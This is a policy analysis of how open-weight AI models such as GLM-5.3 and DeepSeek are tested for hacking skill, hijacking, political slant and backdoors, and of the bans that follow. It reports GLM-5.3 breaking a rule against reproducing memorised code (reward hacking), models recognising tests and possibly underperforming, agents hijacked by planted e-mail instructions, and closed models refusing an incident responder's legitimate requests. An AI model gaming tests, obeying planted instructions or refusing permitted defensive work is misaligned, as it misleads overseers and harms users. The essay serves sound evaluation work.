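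The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The biology tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it practised as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

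The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models do, but the researchers did not think it substantially advanced the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

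A test of the altered model is much better evidence about misuse than a test of the unaltered one. OpenAI had its own training software and experienced staff, so an amateur was unlikely to do better soon. But the result is not an upper limit on how dangerous the model could become, because a later training method might work better. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and a different team might have tried harder to make it dangerous.

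OpenAI ran its study while it could still withhold the weights, but the method also works after release. CAISI or UK AISI could download a model and train it in the same way. The work would cost far more than an ordinary test, since training a model takes much more memory than running it, and someone has to prepare suitable tasks. The tester would also have to secure the resulting model, which would be more dangerous than the one it downloaded.

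Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example of testing for the risks particular to open weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for these risks. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and apply them to the testing of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met all four criteria, and most met none.

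The RAND count covers testing practice, so it does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. But most of them have no known full set of tests suited to open weights. A government body that tests such a model after release may be the first to look for the risks of open weights. The published tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not include malicious fine-tuning.

### Five evaluations of GLM-5.3

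GLM-5.3 is a useful check on how far evaluators agree, because five organisations published results on its hacking skill between August and October 2026.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead is too small to mean much, because Z.ai ran the 1,507 tasks only once, and with that many tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by a percentage point. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far below Fable 5's 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5%. Whether GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up therefore depends on which test is used.

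In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56. If the attempts were independent, the difference between the two totals would have a standard error of about 10, so the gap of six could easily be chance and does not show that Mythos Preview was better.

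Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, its own set of simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the successful runs, the model moved between machines on the simulated network and wrote and repaired its own scripts until it reached the target data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

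Japan's AI Safety Institute published its results on October 30. It used ExploitBench, as Z.ai and CAISI had, so the three sets of scores can be compared. All scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Tester | How the tester scored each task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | everything achieved across three "revisions" | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| CAISI | best of three attempts (for GLM-5.3) | 21.4 and 24 (July reports) | about 61 |
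| Japan's institute, first run | one attempt | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, corrected run | one attempt | 21.0 | 52.1 |

In every tester's results except the first Japanese run, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. However, Z.ai may have taken its figures for the older models from published results instead of testing those models itself. Its 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3 match the joint report by UK AISI and CAISI, and its notes on ExploitBench describe running only GLM-5.3.

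The first Japanese run went badly wrong. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, much less than GLM-5.2, although other evaluators had reported a large improvement. 日本時事新聞 describes how the institute looked through its records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have earned points on them even with a perfect exploit.

The problem was probably in the harness, the program that passes tasks and results to the model. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it acts, and over a long task it may need to see that thinking again. The institute sent earlier reasoning back to the model, included newly received reasoning in the text the model could see, and explicitly turned on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 points, almost 14 times its earlier score. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it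 could not say which mattered most.

The institute caught this mistake because the score was so implausible. If the fault had only halved GLM-5.3's score, the model would still have come out ahead of GLM-5.2, and the result might have looked reasonable. The institute had used the same harness for both models, which normally helps make a comparison fair, but here it put them in the wrong order.

Smaller differences in method also affect scores. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to differences in instructions, software and token budgets.

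The remaining gap between CAISI's 61% and Japan's 52% on ExploitBench is easier to explain, because CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and kept the best. A model with a one-in-five chance of completing a task has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Both ways of scoring are legitimate. One attempt shows how reliable the model is, while the best of several is closer to what an attacker cares about, since attackers can usually try again. The institute estimated the cost at about $16.57 per task at listed prices, so three attempts would cost about $50.

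ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's success rate of 12%, but they include credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program. Only seven of GLM-5.3's 41 results in Japan (17%) reached arbitrary code execution. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%, a range that includes Anthropic's figure.

CAISI's and Anthropic's comparisons also roughly agree. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic had announced in April, about four months before GLM-5.3.

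The testers have different interests. Z.ai wants customers for its model, while Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit if customers thought GLM-5.3 unsafe. Neither CAISI nor the Japanese institute sells a model. It is reassuring that such different organisations all found a large improvement, and that none of those comparing GLM-5.3 with the newest American models found it as good at building exploits or carrying out long attacks. Anthropic and Irregular also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse.

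Outside testing also supports Z.ai's claims about ordinary programming. FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects run by the company Proximal, ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This is better evidence than the 50% improvement Z.ai reports on its private coding test, which nobody else can check.

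### Answers the model already knew

A score can also be too high if the model saw a public benchmark's questions or answers in training. ExploitBench uses known flaws. Analyses, fixes and even working exploits for some of them are on the internet, and GLM-5.3 may have seen them in training. The Japanese institute could not tell whether the model had worked out its exploits or partly remembered them. Its results also don't show whether GLM-5.3 can find previously unknown flaws.

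Irregular found more direct evidence by planting new vulnerabilities in open-source programs and having GLM-5.3 look for them. The researchers reviewed records of successful runs with help from an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them. Someone who knows the original program well can spot an altered line without understanding why it is dangerous. In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it supported something GLM-5.3 had already found, so memory does not explain all of its success.

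For its own cyber tests, Z.ai removed the history of changes to the code and blocked all but a few websites. These measures stop a model from looking up an answer but not from remembering one. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 over its American rivals.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. The researchers called this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking the rules of the task. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted these attempts as successes.

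Memorised answers make it harder to treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability. GLM-5.3 can certainly do the tasks it did in the test, but it may do worse on unfamiliar ones. How much that matters depends on what the model is used for. An exploit that a model remembers can still work against a company that has not installed the fix, but the same score could badly mislead a company choosing a model to search its own unpublished software for flaws.

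Test environments also leave out obstacles that real attackers face. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, but taking control of V8 is only part of an attack on a real browser, which has further defences, including a sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The simulated company network used by UK AISI and CAISI has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. It also contains an attack route that its designers deliberately included.

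### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows instructions or deceives its user. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Until recently, evaluation awareness seemed to be mainly a problem with American models. In June 2026 the Singapore laboratory Neo Research reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). The laboratory tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai on fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, in which something threatens a model's goals or continued operation. DeepSeek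 V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the American models in the comparison, scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness.

Neo Research attributed the rise to a broader improvement in the models' abilities. If that is right, models will probably recognise tests more often with each release. Chow calls the findings "early signs", and they do not show that the Chinese models changed their behaviour because they recognised the test. But a tester who sees good behaviour can no longer assume that the model would behave as well outside the test.

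This doubt applies most to tests set in artificial surroundings. CAISI's hijacking test, for example, uses made-up emails, and a model might be less likely to follow a strange instruction in an office that looks fake. CAISI could check this by making the surroundings more realistic and seeing whether the score changes.

Capability tests are less affected by a model knowing that it is being tested, because that knowledge doesn't enable it to write a working exploit. The model could in principle do badly on purpose, which is one more reason to treat its score as a lower bound. With the weights, researchers can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, even if it writes nothing about it. They can also train it on the task and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast.

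### The conclusions that hold up

The safest conclusions are about things a model has done. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits for some known flaws in V8, and the Japanese institute confirmed this by running the code the model submitted. No later test can overturn that result, but it doesn't show how much the model remembered or whether the exploits would get through a whole browser.

Comparisons between models are fairly reliable when several testers using different tasks rank the models in the same order. For example, GLM-5.3 is clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2. A difference of a few percentage points, or a ranking from one harness that nobody has checked, deserves much less confidence.

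Findings that a model cannot do something are the weakest, and they go out of date quickly. On October 2, 2026, the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, which could not take control of the program in any of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 had already been released weeks earlier, and it succeeded in eight of the tasks when the institute tested it later that month.

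Tests of an open-weight model's behaviour and safeguards can also justify a warning much more easily than a claim that the model is safe. If a model breaks an explicit rule in a test, as GLM-5.3 did when Irregular tested it, users have good reason to expect that it will sometimes break rules when they use it. But if it follows the rules, it may have recognised the test, and if it refuses harmful requests, someone can retrain it to comply.

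## Can a published result warn those who adopt the model?

A business that wants an open-weight model to answer its customers' e-mails cares whether the model will cause trouble for the business itself, and cares little about how well it can attack a browser. A stranger might take over the model by sending it an e-mail. The model might also write code with security holes, favour a government in its answers, or behave badly in situations that nobody tested.

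### How an e-mail can take over an agent

An agent receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the e-mail it has just opened as one long text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to read. In agent hijacking, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in material that the agent is likely to open.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, explains how to test whether an agent can be hijacked. CAISI started with AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings (an office, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank). The tester gives the agent an ordinary job and simulated tools, such as ones for reading and sending e-mails. Something the agent reads while doing the job contains an attack, such as an instruction to send a login code to a stranger. If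 the agent carries out the attacker's task, the tester counts it as hijacked. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

CAISI added some tasks with more damaging attacks. One attack was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, and another to make it send a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user was meeting.

The result depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office jobs and measuring them on others. The best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A good score against old attacks is therefore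 weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who has studied it.

Attackers can also try again. Across five of the attacker's tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, almost all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the average must include some attacks that hardly ever worked. An adopter should look at the results for each task, because leaking a folder of files does far more harm than sending a stranger a harmless e-mail.

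In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. But the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Because adopters can't avoid the problem by choosing the most capable model, a published comparison is useful.

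### DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

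Adopters need to know how often the attacks work, which a ratio doesn't show. Ticong (2025) gives one of the underlying figures in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send the attacker a two-factor login code in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. At that rate, a company would be reckless to let the model read outside e-mail and handle login codes at the same time.

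In the announcement, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, also a Chinese model, don't fit that message well. CAISI started with 31 public hijacking attacks, four tasks an attacker might want done, and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of task and hiding place, it picked the attack that had worked best on practice scenarios, then tested it on new ones. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

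CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and a version of DeepSeek V4, but fewer than the American closed models. All three of these named models are Chinese, so an adopter who knows only that a model is Chinese doesn't know how easily someone can hijack it.

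The GLM-5.2 result has limits. The 31 attacks were public, so Z.ai could have trained the model to resist them. The tailored attacks covered only one task and one hiding place. The comparison with closed models was uneven because only the closed models had filters. An adopter who put a filter in front of GLM-5.2 might close part of the gap.

Many adopters mainly need to know how open-weight models compare with each other. A company that has to keep its data on its own servers usually can't use a closed model, however secure that model is.

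### Flaws in code and hidden behaviour

There is much less evidence about code security. CAISI's programming tests measure whether a model's code passes a set of checks, but working code can still have security flaws.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) says the committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. A company could try such a model on a hundred ordinary programming jobs, find nothing wrong, and later get worse code for a client whose work concerns Tibet. A tester can look for the problem by giving the model the same job with and without the sensitive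 words and counting the security flaws in each version.

A flaw like this could arise by accident during training, but someone could also plant one on purpose. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists model poisoning, the sabotage of a model during training, among the three main challenges for agent security. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has also named backdoor attacks as a risk. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful.

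Testing is a weak defence against backdoors because the tester would have to guess the trigger. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports no backdoor, but its tests could easily have missed one. An adopter worried about backdoors can get more protection by limiting the files, accounts and tools the model can reach, which also reduces the damage from a hijacking.

### Political slant

CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 followed the party's line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

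Language made a bigger difference with Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for DeepSeek.

In October 2026, the testing company Vals AI published a broader study, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government positively by the standards of a liberal democracy, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

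Chinese models generally leaned further towards China, but the groups overlapped. In the study's chart, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 and the American Laguna S 2.1 appear among the Chinese models, while China's MiMo V2.6 Pro is next to Gemini 4 Argon and Mistral Large 4. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and began to list the documented areas.

The same model could also score differently depending on how Ozerov used it. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. Telling Chinese models that they were working for a company in the United States generally reduced their slant, and running them as agents apparently did too. When Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester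 expected. A slant score from an English chat is therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave in, for example, a Chinese-language help desk.

Slant can also appear in work that isn't about politics. In some routine tasks, several models, including OpenAI's newest image model, used official Chinese wording that implies Taiwan is part of China. A newspaper or translation service should probably care about this, especially if nobody checks the output, though a food-delivery company may not.

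### Use before and after the warnings

Companies had warning about DeepSeek long before CAISI evaluated it. In January 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI found DeepSeek "highly susceptible" to planted instructions, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and the end of September.

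Chinese models also stayed popular after the September warning. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In November and December, Chinese laboratories produced seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including DeepSeek derivatives, according to an article on longform.social. By mid-2026, the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy were publicly promoting Chinese models as a way to cut costs, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. The House committees put the Chinese share of downloads on the leading site for open models at 41% over the preceding year.

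The warning may have had some effect, even though users clearly did not abandon Chinese models in large numbers. CAISI had criticised DeepSeek, but most of the later figures cover Qwen or Chinese models as a whole. An adopter who read the evaluation and moved from DeepSeek to a more secure Chinese model would have heeded the warning without changing the total for Chinese models. Use might also have grown faster without the warning. A better test would compare DeepSeek's weekly downloads with Qwen's before and after September 30, 2025.

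Even weekly downloads are a rough measure of adoption. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that no central source has complete data, because people can run an open model on any suitable computer. A single download might be for a student's experiment or for a service with millions of customers.

The committees' inquiry provides more detail on three companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would show almost none of this use. The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor.

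The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. In the ranking they consulted, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that heeded a warning about one Chinese model might therefore just have picked another. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front, as Smalley reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

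A company may have good reason to adopt a model despite a published warning. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A company can also reasonably decide that it has little to fear from hijacking. A model that only summarises calls has no tools for an attacker to misuse, though a planted instruction could still spoil a summary. An assistant that exchanges messages with strangers is more exposed, particularly if it can change bookings or issue refunds.

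Adopters can often act on a late warning too. DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

### Products that don't name their model

A published warning doesn't help people who don't know it applies to them. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a Cursor customer who read CAISI's findings on Moonshot's Kimi had no reason to connect them with Cursor.

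Many companies could miss a warning about a model because they don't know they are using a derivative of it. Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, which advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. Anyone can rename a derivative and build it into a product, and a company that uses the product may never learn where the model came from.

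Besides restrictions on some uses, the House committees proposed a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. If CAISI found a serious weakness in a Kimi model, a company with such lists could search them for products built on that model. A company that used Cursor would find it this way, and could then switch off any risky features and ask Anysphere whether Composer 2 had the same weakness. The lists would need to give exact versions, because two versions of a model can behave differently, as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 do.

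A company can list the models it downloads itself, and DoorDash evidently knew enough about its own to count them. When a company buys a product, it has to rely on the seller to say which models the product contains, so it would need to require that list in the contract.

The list also can't show whether a derivative has inherited a weakness. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China than the original but still showed its slant at times. Further training could likewise make a model easier or harder to hijack. Someone has to test the derivative to find out. Adopters can do part of this themselves, because CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo.

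### Results that support adoption

A result can also give a company a reason to use a model. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later said that one of its models was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack by sending large numbers of real attack commands and exploits to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to a company account quoted by The Stack. The company complained that these models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", Fortune (2026) reported. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and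 ready before an incident", according to SC Media. The company hosts open models and benefits from their popularity, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and plausible.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 after Hugging Face had given its account, too late to guide the company's choice of model. The assessment would still help another company vet GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, the model complied with requests to build exploits, which is worrying if criminals use it but useful to people investigating them. The hijacking results also matter to investigators, because an attacker writes much of what ends up in an attack log and could plant instructions in it.

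Adopters can use results in this way only if testers publish good results as well as bad ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If officials published only the risks, a company would struggle to tell GLM-5.2 from a model that is much easier to hijack, and it might treat the warnings as advertising for American products.

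## Can it justify procurement bans and other restrictions?

Unlike a published warning, which a company can ignore, a purchasing rule is binding on federal agencies. Governments can bar an open-weight model from their devices, refuse to buy products that contain it, restrict the company that made it, or forbid websites and cloud services to offer it. None of these measures removes the copies on private machines. Test results could help governments decide which models to restrict and for which uses, but most bans so far have not depended on them.

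### What each restriction can stop

A device ban is the easiest restriction to introduce. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one governor's order, which prohibited DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, on other state equipment that contractors use, and on state-run wireless networks. An IT department can block DeepSeek's own app by name. It will have more trouble blocking an American website that runs a downloaded copy of the model, because it can't tell from the address which model the site uses.

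The wording of a ban can leave the same gap. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a Senate bill that covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. An agency using an American product built on DeepSeek's weights could argue that the bill doesn't apply.

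On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products are hard to track and that private use remains legal.

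It can also be unclear how far a contract ban restricts a contractor's internal operations. DHS used a 2018 supply-chain law, which the government had first applied in 2025, to the software company Acronis AG. The National Law Review advised contractors to check whether they sold or used Acronis products, but warned that the rules did not make clear what counted as prohibited "use". The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, was clearer in its new contract clause for AI. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause applies when the government is buying AI, and generally not when contractors use AI internally.

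The Commerce Department's Entity List requires American exporters to get a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technology to a listed company. This can make it harder for a listed AI developer to get chips for its next model, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading the current one. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the list. The company still published the weights of GLM-5.3.

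Financial sanctions would go further, because Americans generally can't do business with a sanctioned company. Bot Mutiny reported that sanctions would have had little immediate effect on Airbnb and DoorDash, which had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers. The House committees found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. An American company could not normally sign one with a sanctioned developer, so sanctions may come to have more effect.

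In July 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The complaint was about distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that American security agencies later accused six Chinese developers of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI's published tests of how well models hack and resist hijacking have little bearing on these proposals, because they don't establish whether a developer copied American models.

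A ban on hosting would affect the most people. The government could order Hugging Face to take down a model and forbid Amazon, Google and Microsoft to offer it. Most businesses would then stop using it. But foreign sites could still offer the files, and people who already had them could pass them on. Hosts would also struggle to recognise modified versions. A site can identify an exact copy by computing a digital fingerprint from the file, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint.

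### Bans that came before the tests

The first government bans on DeepSeek came months before CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models, on September 30, 2025.

| Measure | Date | Compared with CAISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data-protection authority blocks the DeepSeek app | Jan 30, 2025 | 8 months before |
| Taiwan bars DeepSeek from government agencies | Jan 31, 2025 | 8 months before |
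| Australia bars it from government systems | Feb 4, 2025 | almost 8 months before |
| Texas, New York and Virginia restrict it on state devices | by Feb 18, 2025 | over 7 months before |
| The annual US defence act requires the Pentagon to remove it | Dec 2025 | under 3 months after |
| DHS orders civilian agencies to remove it | July 24, 2026 | almost 10 months after |

The early bans were mostly about protecting data. An official who types a secret into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, however well the model behaves, so a government doesn't need a capability test to justify banning the app. This argument is much weaker when the government runs a downloaded copy on its own servers. The remaining worries are then about the model itself, such as whether instructions in a stranger's e-mail can hijack it, and CAISI's tests are more relevant to those.

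DHS had time to use CAISI's results. Under the 2018 law, a council of federal agencies reviews public and non-public information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Anyone can refer a supplier to the council, so CAISI could refer one based on a bad test result.

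The public notice of the DeepSeek order cites the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", so it is unclear whether CAISI's results influenced the order. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the order on other grounds. In the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he called DeepSeek a tool for spying, theft and evading chip controls.

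DHS made its July order public only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). During those three months, a hospital or state agency choosing a model could not have learned from the public record that DHS had judged DeepSeek too risky, but it could have read CAISI's evaluation.

Congress may extend the ban to other developers. Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar federal IT systems from using any AI model from a country that the US classes as a foreign adversary, including China. It had not passed by October 19, 2026, and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

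In November 2026, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee made 12 recommendations. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Smalley reports. The second restriction would apply to private companies, such as a utility that used Qwen to help control a power grid. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, but a good result would not exempt a model from a ban based on its origin.

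The committees cite Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, as a reason to act early. A congressional committee warned about the companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees fear that AI models will be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products.

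A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, but it can be much easier to replace, judging by DoorDash's estimates. The comparison with Huawei is a good reason to keep records of which models are in use, but a weaker reason to ban models before anyone has found a problem.

### Banning by country or by test result

A rule based on country of origin is quick to apply because the agency only has to find out who made the model. The rule also covers dangers that testers may miss, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and it avoids dependence on a supplier that a foreign government can pressure. American law gives the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers, particularly on security grounds.

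A model's origin is a poor predictor of how it behaves. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than several other Chinese models, but a rule based on origin would treat them all the same. It would also allow an American open-weight model that was easier to hijack than GLM-5.2.

Even deciding where a model comes from can be difficult. An early 2026 draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", which it defined as those developed and produced in the United States. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* objected that a typical system might combine an American company's model with training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan. Composer 2, which the American company Anysphere built on a Moonshot model, would also be hard to classify.

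GSA softened its proposed clause in June. The revised version would require contractors to "maximize" their use of qualifying models, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A qualifying model would have to come from a company that is incorporated in the United States and that no foreign government could force to hand over government data. The draft would allow incidental foreign components, but not a core model from a developer controlled by an adversary government (Holland & Knight, 2026).

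Industry wanted more changes. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to drop the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. ACT (2026), another trade group, asked for a risk-based standard. Will reports that Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and would benefit from wide use of open models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

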